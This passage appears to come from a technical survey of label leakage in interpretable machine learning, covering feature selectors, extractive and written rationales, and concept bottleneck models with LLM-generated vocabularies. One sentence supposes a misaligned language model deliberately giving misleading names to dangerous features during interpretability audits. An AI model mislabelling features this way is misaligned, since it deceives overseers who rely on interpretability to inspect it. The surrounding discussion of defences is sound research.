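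Encoding can occur without a training reward. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model, short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a movie with another. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the movie and select all the words on which it based its judgement. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

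Words chosen only to support a prediction can also score highly on EVAL-X. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a classifier's predicted label for a movie review and selected the words in the review most typical of that label. The classifier was 92.5% accurate, and EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten of these words and 92.4% with a hundred. Both drops are smaller than the ten-point drop they treated as a sign of encoding.

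Hsia and colleagues conclude that methods which encode the label can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. This is compatible with the proof of Puli and colleagues because the proof concerns log loss, while Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC. Accuracy can stay high under encoding, as it does in the coin example. The selected words are also real evidence, since a review full of positive words is probably positive, but they make a poor explanation because they leave out any evidence in the review for the opposite label.

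### Attributions that argue for one class

Attribution methods score every feature by how much it contributes to a prediction, and people usually look only at the top scores. Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME compute the scores for one class at a time. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent and proves that they can leak.

The leak is worst when the method explains the true label. Features that count against that label get low scores and are dropped, so the top features can predict the label better than the whole input does. In one example, a hospital discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain". The whole summary implies a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" the chance might appear to be 80%.

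On heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, the top features chosen by many class-dependent methods predicted the true label better than the full input did. Estimation error could explain some of this gain. But two methods that cannot leak in this way also slightly outperformed the full input, each on one dataset, and their gains were smaller, so estimation error probably does not explain most of it.

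Explaining the predicted label instead removes this advantage on average, because the prediction is itself computed from the input. It can still mislead in individual cases. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, highlighting only the notes that support "will die" makes the prediction look much more certain than it is. The proposed remedy is to choose features that keep the label's probabilities close to those from the full input, by minimising

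KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x_S)).

A selection for the patient at 52% would then have to include evidence on both sides.

Experiments support this remedy only weakly when the class-dependent methods explain the predicted label. A method of the proposed kind clearly scored best on the retinal photographs. On the heart recordings, REAL-X, which is also of this kind, almost tied with a class-dependent method, and on the discharge summaries two class-dependent methods scored slightly higher. This may be partly because none of the proposed methods optimises the evaluation score directly.

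### Selecting without looking at what stays hidden

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, set a stricter standard. In their view, a selection should tell the label predictor nothing beyond the values it shows. Let x_in be the shown values, x_ex the hidden ones, and h the selector's choice. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

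p(y | x_in) = p(y | x_in, h),

and no feature leakage if

p(x_ex | x_in) = p(x_ex | x_in, h).

The first condition is essentially the absence of encoding. The second extends it to the rest of the input. The paper illustrates both leaks with two independent coins and a label equal to their sum:

| x1 | x2 | Shown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
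| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows at most one coin per row, but each row gives the label predictor a different input, so the predictor can always recover the label and both coins.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both leaks exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values in that selection, not on the hidden ones. The selector in the table fails this test. x1 is 1 in both the first and third rows, but the selector shows x1 alone only in the first, so the hidden coin must have influenced the choice.

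Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), satisfies the condition by construction. It starts with every feature hidden and at each step uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more. Once it reveals a feature, it can't hide it again. In the example with coins a, b and c, SUWR could reveal c first and then whichever of a and b matters. This reveals two coins instead of one, but the choice between a and b now depends only on c, which is already visible.

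SUWR must make its first choice without using the input, since it has not yet revealed any features. The no-leakage condition itself requires this. Suppose a selector may show only one of two features, and every combination of their values can occur. If it showed x1 more often when x1 is high, it would show x2 less often then, so a person who saw x2 would learn something about the hidden x1. A selector that shows one feature per case therefore leaks unless it always shows the same feature or picks at random with the same probabilities for every input.

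This rules out many of the explanations people want. A doctor who asks for the most important sentence in a patient's record wants a choice based on the whole record, but SUWR would have to start at a position chosen in advance. The method suits forms and small images, where a position means roughly the same thing in every case, better than free text.

To check existing selectors for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a task with ten coins and closely approximated the best accuracy that any leak-free selector could reach for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two coins, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR stayed within the limit.

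Leakage seems to have hurt performance on new data. In three synthetic tasks with a feature like coin c, SUWR reached AUCs of 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, against 0.792, 0.791 and 0.877 for the best of the other selectors. The researchers suggest that leaky selectors overfit because they can memorise many different codes. Preventing leakage hurt performance much more in concept models with incomplete concept sets, which cannot add a missing concept the way a selector can reveal more of the input when it needs more evidence.

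### Extractive rationales

Selectors for text are older than most of these tests. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a generator to select words from a beer review and a label predictor to estimate the beer's ratings from those words alone. Nobody told the model which words to select. An early interpretability regulariser guided the choice:

Ω(z) = λ₁·‖z‖ + λ₂·Σ|z_t − z_{t−1}|,

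where z_t is 1 if the generator selects word t. The first term, for sparsity, counts the selected words. The second, for continuity, counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases. Six consecutive words in the middle of a review cost 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, and six scattered ones cost 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

The method worked well on these reviews. When it explained ratings of appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that used attention weights to pick words. The method's figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%, respectively.

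However, the penalty does not require the selected words to be meaningful. Selecting a single full stop in the middle of a review adds λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the penalty, less than selecting any phrase. If the generator selects a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, the label predictor can predict the sentiment from the punctuation. Yu and colleagues described this failure, which researchers call degeneration, in 2019. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a standard model selecting only a full stop to explain a positive rating of a beer's appearance.

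Many remedies give the model some access to the rest of the text. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), the 3PLAYER method adds a second label predictor that reads only the unselected words, and another method makes the generator and label predictor share an encoder. If training requires the unselected words to be uninformative, a punctuation code no longer works, because it leaves the sentiment words unselected. But the requirement still allows the selection that hides coin c, because once the selector has removed the coin that matters, the two remaining coins carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that two tests based on unselected inputs give this selection a perfect score.

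Liu and colleagues argue that degeneration can happen even when the data contain no misleading correlations. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the label predictor receives only the ones the generator selects. If the generator happens to select them slightly more often in positive reviews, the label predictor learns to associate them with positive reviews, which rewards the generator for selecting them there even more often.

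Their first experiment is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. They trained a generator on the penalty alone, so that it selected about 10% of each review roughly at random. A label predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns. But it did much worse on new reviews, so it may simply have memorised its training fragments. The 58% may also understate how much the fragments reveal about the label, because the second predictor had never trained on fragments.

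Their remedy adds an attacker, a second generator that selects words to make the label predictor give the wrong answer. If the label predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select them from negative reviews. The label predictor then learns to give all classes equal probability given the attacker's selections, so the first generator can no longer use punctuation to encode the label.

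This improved the overlap between selected words and human annotations in all nine beer settings. The largest gain was for appearance, where the F1 score rose from 48.8% to 57.8% and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. On hotel reviews rated for service, the standard model got 97.5% of labels right but had an F1 score of only 33.5%, which the attacker raised to 47.1%. The text experiments used a single random seed, but the improvements are consistent. More than half of the selection error on hotel service still remained, and it could not be detected from the high accuracy.

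Penalties on the selection are still in use. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) computes a separate selection for each class and penalises its average size, with a weaker penalty for incorrect classes. It also has a smoothness term.

### Written rationales

A written rationale can state the answer outright. For example, "The answer is B because B is correct" lets a reader predict B without learning why it is correct. Puli and colleagues leave extending their tests to free text for future work, because a written rationale has no fixed set of positions whose values one can compare with the choice of positions.

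Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measure whether a rationale helps an observer to predict a model's output. The observer is another language model, called the simulator. It predicts the output ŷ from the input x alone, from the rationale e alone, and from both. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the rationale alone. The score first measures the benefit of rationales separately for the leaking group (k = 1) and the non-leaking group (k = 0):

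LAS_k = average over group k of (1[ŷ | x,e] − 1[ŷ | x]),

where 1[·] is 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly and 0 otherwise. The final score is the plain average, LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak the answer and 10 do not. Without a rationale, the simulator is right 60% of the time in both groups. The leaking rationales raise its accuracy to 100%, and the others make no difference. The ordinary gain is 36 percentage points, but LAS is only 20 because it weights the two groups equally. The adjustment reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it, since all of the LAS in this example still comes from rationales that leak.

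One of the methods that Hase and colleagues introduced scored about as well as human explanations on answering commonsense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained models to make rationales useful to the simulator while penalising leakage, which sometimes raised the score.

The yes-or-no definition of leakage is crude. A good reason often lets a reader guess the conclusion, so the definition can group an informative rationale with one that merely states the answer. If nearly all rationales leak, half the score depends on the few that do not, so the score is noisy.

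REV, a metric from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2023), instead asks what a rationale adds to a restatement of the answer. For each question, it constructs a baseline sentence b that combines the question and answer without giving a reason, such as "Milk stays fresh in a refrigerator". For a rationale r and label y, the score is

REV = log p(y | r,b) − log p(y | b).

A rationale that only repeats the baseline should score about zero, while a rationale such as "cold slows the growth of bacteria" can score higher. The score depends on the trained language models used to compute the two probabilities. Because the baseline already contains the answer, a model that extracts it perfectly gains nothing from the rationale.

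Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that existing metrics still work badly on rationales that leak the label. Their alternative, RORA, uses a small model to find the parts of a rationale that give away the label, then trains the evaluating model not to rely on them. RORA comes closer to detecting label paraphrase than the tests for selectors do. For example, a selector that shows the word "sports" whenever an article contains it may pass every test for encoding, because the word itself predicts the label.

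## The case for requiring features to be readable text

A written rationale can contain the answer because the model writes a new one for each input. A readable feature can instead be a fixed phrase, such as "has whiskers", with a score that varies from photograph to photograph. The argument for requiring such phrases is that they leave no room for a private code between the encoder and the label predictor. Training can give an unnamed number or vector any meaning, including one that people don't know, but it can't change what "has whiskers" already means to English speakers.

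People can also judge without the model whether a fixed phrase fits a photograph, so they can check the phrase's score even if nobody has annotated the dataset. The wording of the phrases holds too little information to store the species labels. Choosing 32 phrases from a pool of 10,000 takes at most about 425 bits, while the labels of the 5,994 training photographs in the bird dataset contain up to about 46,000 bits.

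The case is strongest when training cannot change the score either. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) computes scores with CLIP, which turns the image and the phrase into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings. In the OR example, the joint loss rewarded the encoder for moving an output from 0.1 to 0.4. Here CLIP stays frozen, so the label loss cannot change the encoder. Training can only choose phrases and set the weights on their scores.

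### Vocabularies written by language models

The most common way to get readable features is to have a language model write a list of concepts and then filter the list. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave GPT-3 the name of each class and asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then removed any concept that:

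- was longer than 30 characters;
- had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the name of any class;
- had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list;
- never scored highly with CLIP on the training images; or
- had CLIP scores that the trained concept layer could not reproduce.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Only the 0.85 rule is meant to stop features from paraphrasing the label, which would give explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat".

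On CIFAR-10, the rule deleted "a cat", "a deer", "a horse", "a plane", "a car", "car", "cars", "vehicle", "animal" and "truck driver". Most of these restate a class. In a model trained without any of the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". But "animal", which the rule deleted for being too close to "dog", applies to six of the ten classes, and "truck driver" refers to a person.

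It also misses some paraphrases. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of which is "hamper". For a photograph of a hamper, one of the five most active concepts was "a laundry basket", which is nearly a synonym. The rule also kept "a poodle", although "miniature poodle" is a class. That case is more debatable because "a poodle" also covers larger and smaller poodles, but it reveals most of the answer, and a concept about size could supply the rest. The rule compares one concept with one class name at a time, so it cannot detect a combination of concepts that amounts to the name.

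Accuracy doesn't show whether the rule against class names has worked. Without the rule, accuracy was 86.74% on CIFAR-10 and 71.93% on ImageNet, compared with 86.26% and 71.89% with all the filters. Removing class names therefore barely reduces accuracy, but the small difference also suggests that the remaining concepts carry nearly as much information about the label.

The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and Oikarinen and colleagues chose their thresholds mainly by trial and error. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 0.9 with an encoder trained on medical images and text, but the same cosine may not indicate the same degree of similarity in two encoders. The original method is still in use. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies similar filters to concepts from GPT-4, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and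 colleagues, 2026) keeps the three prompts and the 0.85 threshold. On CIFAR-100, the latter paper's filters for length, class names and duplicates cut the average list from 26.42 concepts per class to 17.49. Its model averaged 71.08% accuracy on four benchmarks when limited to five concepts for each comparison between an image and a class.

Other filters compare spelling instead of embeddings. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards every concept that contains a class name or part of one. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) rejects concepts that share a word with the class name, but makes an exception for words that describe colours, shapes, body parts and the like, so "red fur" could survive for the class "red fox". It also requires each concept to be two or three lowercase words. Spelling rules would miss synonyms such as "laundry basket" and "hamper".

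The selection that follows a filter can work against it. Yang and colleagues collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, split them into short concepts and deleted the class names. They then chose concepts partly by a discriminability score,

D(c) = Σ s(y|c) · log s(y|c),

where s(y|c) is class y's share of the concept's total similarity to all the classes. With four classes, a concept equally similar to all of them scores −2 bits, and a concept similar to only one would score 0, the maximum. A perfect synonym for a class name is therefore an ideal choice, and only the deletion of class names stands in its way. A second term rewards variety. With all the training data, the method averaged 85.7% accuracy on 11 datasets, against 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, so readable features cost less than two points.

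### Learned embeddings pulled towards language

Long lists of concepts are hard to read even when each concept is clear. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, used the labels to find a much shorter list. They began with K free vectors, E₁ to E_K, of the same length as CLIP's embeddings, and trained them with a classifier to predict the label. Left alone, such vectors could end up far from anything that language expresses, so the researchers added a penalty on their distance from the embeddings of real phrases. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

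L = L_Y + λ · Σ √[(E_j − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E_j − μ)],

where μ is the average of the phrase embeddings and S, their covariance, describes how they spread around it. The term in the sum is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If phrases typically vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, unrelated direction, a shift of 0.1 costs 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

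After training, the researchers match each vector in turn to the unused phrase with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then discard the vectors, score the images against the chosen phrases and train a new linear classifier on the scores. The table gives the accuracy of this final classifier on the 200 bird species.

| Number of phrases | Label loss only | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
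| 8 | 31.67% | 30.76% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 47.87% |
| 32 | 55.88% | 60.27% |
| 64 | 60.73% | 64.25% |

With 32 or 64 phrases, the penalty raised accuracy by about four points, probably because vectors closer to real text lose less when a phrase replaces them. With 8 or 16, it lowered accuracy slightly, and the paper's main results for those sizes are the ones without the penalty.

The penalty does not require a vector to mean anything. A vector at μ has a distance of zero, even though no phrase means "the average of all phrases". The penalty also does not refer to the label, and the embedding of a bird's name may be just as typical of text as the embedding of "red breast". The matching step does more to rule out a private code, because it leaves no free vectors in the finished model. This protection is weaker for long lists, since Yan and colleagues also found that 512 random words or word combinations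 classified the birds as well as GPT-3's phrases did.

### Gradient descent over tokens

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, make readability part of the loss. Their experiments start with an existing feature that is active on some tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and inactive on others, and the task is to find a name for it.

The name begins as a probability distribution p over every token in a language model's vocabulary. Multiplying p by the model's embedding matrix gives a blend of tokens, which goes into a prompt that asks whether a particular word in a sentence is an example of the concept. The probability that the model answers yes for token t is m(t). Gradient descent then adjusts p to minimise

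L = L_acc + λ_ent · L_ent + λ_kl · L_kl.

- **Accuracy:** L_acc = −(1/n) · Σ [f(t) log m(t) + (1 − f(t)) log(1 − m(t))], where f(t) is 1 if the feature is active on token t and 0 if it is not. This term is low when the name predicts where the feature is active.
- **Entropy:** L_ent = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This term is 0 when all the probability is on one token and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. It penalises blends, which may predict well but which nobody can read.
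- **Naturalness:** L_kl = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where q is the model's own prediction of which token would come at that point in the prompt. For a name that consists of one token, the penalty is 6.6 bits if the model gives that token a probability of 1%, and 13.3 bits if it gives it 0.01%.

The search found suitable names for four artificial features: "animal" for words that refer to animals, "number" for digits and number words, "mamm" for mammals, and the Chinese word for "Chinese" for Chinese text. The last two show that the naturalness term only loosely constrains the result. The search returned "mamm" even though the vocabulary contains "mammals", and it returned a Chinese name although the prompt was in English. The naturalness term had its lowest weight, 0.05, in the Chinese case.

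The search failed in two cases. When the training text contained few animals other than mammals, it returned "animal" for the mammal feature, because the broader name was rarely wrong. For palindromes it returned "a", because the language model could not recognise palindromes even when the prompt contained the right word. Names are also limited to one token, which usually rules out even a short phrase like "black wing". Schulz and Fallows suggest optimising several positions at once to allow longer names. They tuned the settings separately for each feature, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how reliably.

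One proposed use of the method is in safety research, where a misaligned language model might deliberately give misleading names to dangerous features. In this method, the language model only judges names and does not propose them.

This loss has a serious gap as a defence against label leakage. A good name should restate what the feature detects, and all four successes do that, but if f(t) were the label of a prediction task, the loss would reward the name of the label. For example, none of the three terms would discourage a classifier of animal words from using "animal" as its only feature, because the word is accurate, natural and a single token.

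### Features that language models find in the data

A language model can also read the inputs and describe how they differ. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a model compare two items at a time, name the features on which they differ and state which item has more of each. A second call groups similar descriptions into shared features. A statistical model then estimates a score for every item on every feature. If Δ is the difference between two items' scores on a feature, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, then

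P(the model mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ),

P(it picks the first item, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β).

Here γ sets how readily the model mentions that feature overall, and β is its bias towards the first item. If γ is −3 and β is 0, the model mentions the feature in 9% of comparisons between items with equal scores, and in 50% when the scores differ by 3. In that second case, it picks the item with the higher score 95% of the time. Failing to mention a feature therefore counts as evidence that the items have similar scores on it. The researchers drop features whose scores the comparisons cannot determine reliably.

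They tested the method on 200 synthetic cover letters with planted properties such as years of experience and school prestige. They checked whether a discovered feature's scores followed a planted property and whether its name was close to the property's name. Checking both can expose a feature that measures one thing under the name of another. The method recovered all the planted properties. A language model shown the whole dataset, or samples of it, missed some properties and merged others. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions, the method predicted persuasion about as accurately as established methods.

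The comparisons do not require the label, so nothing pushes the language model towards features that predict it. This reduces the risk that a feature will paraphrase the label, but does not remove it. Comparing two cover letters could easily produce the feature "stronger candidate", which is close to the hiring decision.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses labels directly to find concepts. Because it aims to explain a language model's predictions, it uses those predictions as labels instead of the true ones. The procedure draws batches with equal numbers of examples from each class, extracts concepts that distinguish the classes, and regularly discards those that are rare or that fit every class. Each value of a concept corresponds to a set of classes, so scoring a text on a concept comes close to judging which labels fit the text. These rules select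 for predictive concepts, and no concept can predict the label better than a paraphrase of it.

### How class names let the label in

Prompts that contain class names introduce the label before training starts. If GPT-3 lists the features of a miniature poodle, its phrases describe that class, and a classifier can learn to predict "miniature poodle" when those phrases score highly. Superclasses, which GPT-3 is also prompted to list, are broader versions of the label itself.

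*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe each class by attributes such as colour and shape, and its classifier scores each class only on its own descriptions. This is meant to stop the classifier from recognising a tiger by the jungle around it. But training also adjusts the image features so that the correct class's description scores highest on each attribute. An image's colour feature can therefore match "dark grey" because it encodes that the bird is a sooty albatross, whether or not the grey is visible.

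The label can also enter through automatic annotation. In the basic procedure of Shi and colleagues, an object detector searches each training image only for the concepts written for that image's class. If "whiskers" is listed for cats but not for dogs, the detector cannot mark whiskers as present on a dog. Training then combines a loss for matching these annotations with a label loss, much like joint training in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

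*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one popular method depends on class names. The method compares an image with prompts such as "strawberry, which is red" and presents "red" as a reason for the prediction. On ImageNet, accuracy was 59.5% with such prompts, 55.3% with class names alone and 15.5% with descriptions alone. A high score attributed to "red" therefore comes mostly from the word "strawberry" in the prompt.

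The descriptions still do better than chance, since guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The drop also does not apply directly to label-free bottleneck models, which leave the class name out of the text they score. Gare and colleagues criticise those models more broadly, arguing that their concepts describe a class in general and not the images at hand. For example, a language model describes strawberries as red, but in a dataset of sketches they have no colour.

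In July 2026 they proposed choosing attributes by looking at images instead. CLIP scores a large pool of attributes against labelled training images, a linear classifier learns which attributes indicate which classes, and the method keeps the attributes with the largest weights for each class. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when prompts contain only attributes.

| Source of the attributes | Five per class | No limit |
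|---|---|---|
| Language model's pool, chosen from images | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| Larger pool from attribute datasets, chosen from images | 23.8% | 45.5% |

Using images to choose attributes from the same pool improved on the original 15.5%, which supports Gare and colleagues' conclusion that the selection matters. But with no limit on the number of attributes, changing the pool added 27 points, far more than changing the selection did. This contradicts their conclusion that the vocabulary does not matter. Those long lists are also much less readable than lists of five attributes.

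The results do not test the sketch example either, because the researchers chose the attributes from ordinary photographs and reused them unchanged on the sketches. Five attributes from the language model's pool raised accuracy on sketches only from 9.6% to 10.6%, and removing the limit lowered it to 7.1%.

The proposal has the advantage of drawing phrases from a general pool that nobody wrote for the task, but labels still determine which phrases the model keeps. Gare and colleagues also remove class names from the pool, although a synonym could remain, and training would favour selecting it. Earlier results suggest that class names in the prompts may matter less once labelled images guide the selection. When Yan and colleagues replaced phrases written for the 200 bird species with phrases written for ImageNet's classes, accuracy with 32 phrases went from 60.27% to 60.41%.

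### Form, class names and meaning

These methods penalise different things. In the table, "meaning" refers to whether a feature's name fits its values.

| Method | Form | Similarity to the class name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | More than 30 characters | Cosine above 0.85 | Values that do not follow CLIP's scores |
| *Concept Flow Models* | Nothing | Shared spelling | Nothing |
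| Yan and colleagues | Distance from typical text embeddings | Nothing | Nothing |
| Schulz and Fallows | Blends and unlikely tokens | Nothing | Names that predict the feature's activity poorly |
| Arnaudo and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Scores that comparisons cannot determine |
| Gare and colleagues | Nothing | Shared spelling | Attributes that do not help to identify the class in images |

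Checks that a feature means what its text says mostly rely on another model's judgement. Agreement with CLIP does not guarantee that a score measures what its phrase describes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which label-free models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after researchers deleted the relevant part of the image.

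Even a perfect check on meaning would not exclude a paraphrase of the label. The feature "mention of sports terminology" has 29 characters, so it fits the 30-character limit. A spelling filter would catch it because it contains "sports", but would accept "talk of teams and matches", which is short, natural and easy to apply to an article, and which could be scored with complete accuracy. The 0.85 rule would reject that phrase only if the encoder placed it close enough to "sports", however often the phrase and the label apply to the same articles.

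## The case for requiring features to differ from the label

Wang and colleagues require more of a feature than a readable name. Independent readers must be able to apply its definition in the same way, and the definition must not restate the label, as "talk of teams and matches" does for sports news. The researchers built a method for finding such features and compared it with the text bottleneck model, in which a single language model both generates the concepts and measures them.

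### How a text bottleneck model comes to restate its label

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the text bottleneck model, which starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 sees training texts that the model currently mispredicts, along with their labels, and proposes a new concept to help separate them. For restaurant reviews with star ratings, GPT-4 might propose "menu variety", with a question to ask about each review and a guide to the possible answers. GPT-4 then answers the question for every review, the model converts the answers into numbers such as +1, 0 and −1, and a linear layer predicts the rating from them. The model keeps a concept only if it improves the predictions.

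This procedure favours label paraphrases because it prompts for concepts that separate texts with different labels, then keeps those that improve accuracy. If the concept is "overall restaurant quality", GPT-4 in effect rates the restaurant when it answers the concept question, and the linear layer only copies that rating. A reader who inspects the linear layer therefore can't see how GPT-4 made the decision.

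Three of the researchers checked the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% of the concepts leaked the label. In five runs on the restaurant reviews, the mean squared error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two runs with the lowest error both contained leaking concepts, such as "dining experience" and "overall restaurant quality", so a developer who chose the run with the lowest error would have chosen one of these.

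### Agreement between readers and correlation with the label

Wang and colleagues require two things of a feature f:

- **Conceptual clarity:** κ(f) ≥ 0.70, where κ(f) is Cohen's kappa between two independent annotators who have only the written definition.
- **Label disentanglement:** |ρ(f,y)| ≤ τ, where ρ(f,y) is the correlation between the feature's values and the label on held-out texts, and τ is a cap that the user chooses.

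The first requirement comes from social science, where researchers write a codebook, have several people apply it independently, and report how well they agree. If p_o is the share of texts on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If annotators each find a feature in half the texts, they would agree on 50% of texts by chance, so a kappa of 0.70 requires agreement on 85%. If each finds it in only 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same kappa requires agreement on nearly 95%. The 0.70 cut-off is a convention. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common standard and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

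The second requirement limits how well one feature can predict the label. When the two classes are equally common and the feature is present in half the texts, its correlation with the label is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of predicting the label from that feature alone. A cap of 0.60 on this correlation therefore allows a feature that predicts the label with 80% accuracy. Unlike task leakage scores, the cap doesn't require true concept values, so it also works for features without annotations.

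### Matched pairs, a second examiner and residual gain

LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD) begins by showing a language model a random group of texts from each class and asking for features that distinguish the groups. The first one to three accepted features usually capture most of the easily predicted signal. LFD then gives the model pairs of fairly similar texts with opposite labels. If two business stories about the same company have different labels, their shared subject cannot be the reason, so the model has to look for a narrower difference. LFD excludes the most similar pairs, which are near-duplicates with only superficial differences, and the least similar, which have too little in common.

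The model proposes two kinds of feature. A lexical feature, such as "contains a final game score", comes with a regular expression, a text pattern that a computer can search for. A semantic feature, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative", comes with step-by-step instructions for a reader.

Grok-4-fast-reasoning proposes the features, and gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-chat separately apply each definition for the kappa test. The three models come from different companies and are assigned different tasks so that none checks its own proposals. Lexical features always pass the test because a regular expression gives the same result every time.

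The method then tests whether adding each surviving feature to those already accepted improves predictions on held-out texts. If a sports classifier already has "contains a final game score", a new feature must help with articles that this one misclassifies. The last step removes any feature the classifier doesn't need.

This residual test, which Wang and colleagues argue discourages paraphrases, mainly prevents a second one. If the first accepted feature restates the label, the method keeps it and rejects later restatements because they add nothing. The kappa test is similarly limited. It may reject a vague paraphrase such as "is the tone ironic?" because annotators disagree about irony, but a paraphrase of "sports" should pass because people rarely disagree about what sports news is. Preventing paraphrases therefore depends mostly on matching the texts and asking for narrow rules, unless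 the user also caps correlation.

### What a kappa of 0.70 says about errors

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on annotation errors from kappa. Suppose that every text has a correct answer for the feature, and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability η. Suppose also that their errors are independent and equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)² + η². For a feature present in half the texts, chance agreement is 0.5, so

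κ = [(1 − η)² + η² − 0.5] / 0.5 = (1 − 2η)².

Solving for the error rate gives η = (1 − √κ)/2, which is about 0.08 at a kappa of 0.70. The same error rate gives a lower kappa when a feature is rare or very common, such as about 0.31 for a feature present in 5% of texts. An error rate of 0.08 is therefore the highest any feature can have and still pass, if the assumptions hold.

The researchers then use a theorem about learning from noisy data to estimate how much these errors could harm the classifier. The theorem gives an upper limit on how far a trained classifier falls short of the best possible one, and noise multiplies that limit by 1/(1 − 2η), which is about 1.20 here.

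This second step is weaker than the first because the theorem concerns errors in labels, and here the errors are in the features. If a feature's correct values matched the label exactly and annotators got 8% of them wrong, a classifier given the annotators' values would be wrong about 8% of the time, however much data it had. The proposed limit shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, so it cannot hold for such a classifier. Wang and colleagues call the result stylised and warn that it does not treat the features' errors jointly. The limit on η remains useful as a check on individual features.

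Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Two copies of the same model would make identical errors and agree perfectly, however often they were wrong.

### Results on ten tasks

The researchers tested the method on ten yes-or-no tasks, each with 1,000 texts divided equally between the classes. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing scores 0.5. "Word counts" is a linear classifier that uses as many individual words as LFD has features. The sparse probe is a linear classifier trained to rely on few of the 3,072 unnamed numbers in a text embedding. An asterisk marks tasks where the text bottleneck model had a concept whose correlation with the label was above 0.60.

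| Task | LFD | Text bottleneck | Word counts | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.485 | 0.585 |
| Loan applications | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.715 |
| News: science and technology | 0.855 | 0.835* | 0.705 | 0.915 |
| News: sports | 0.885 | 0.980* | 0.820 | 0.990 |
| News: world | 0.810 | 0.830* | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| News: business | 0.750 | 0.795* | 0.680 | 0.895 |
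| Gaslighting | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.620 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.630 |
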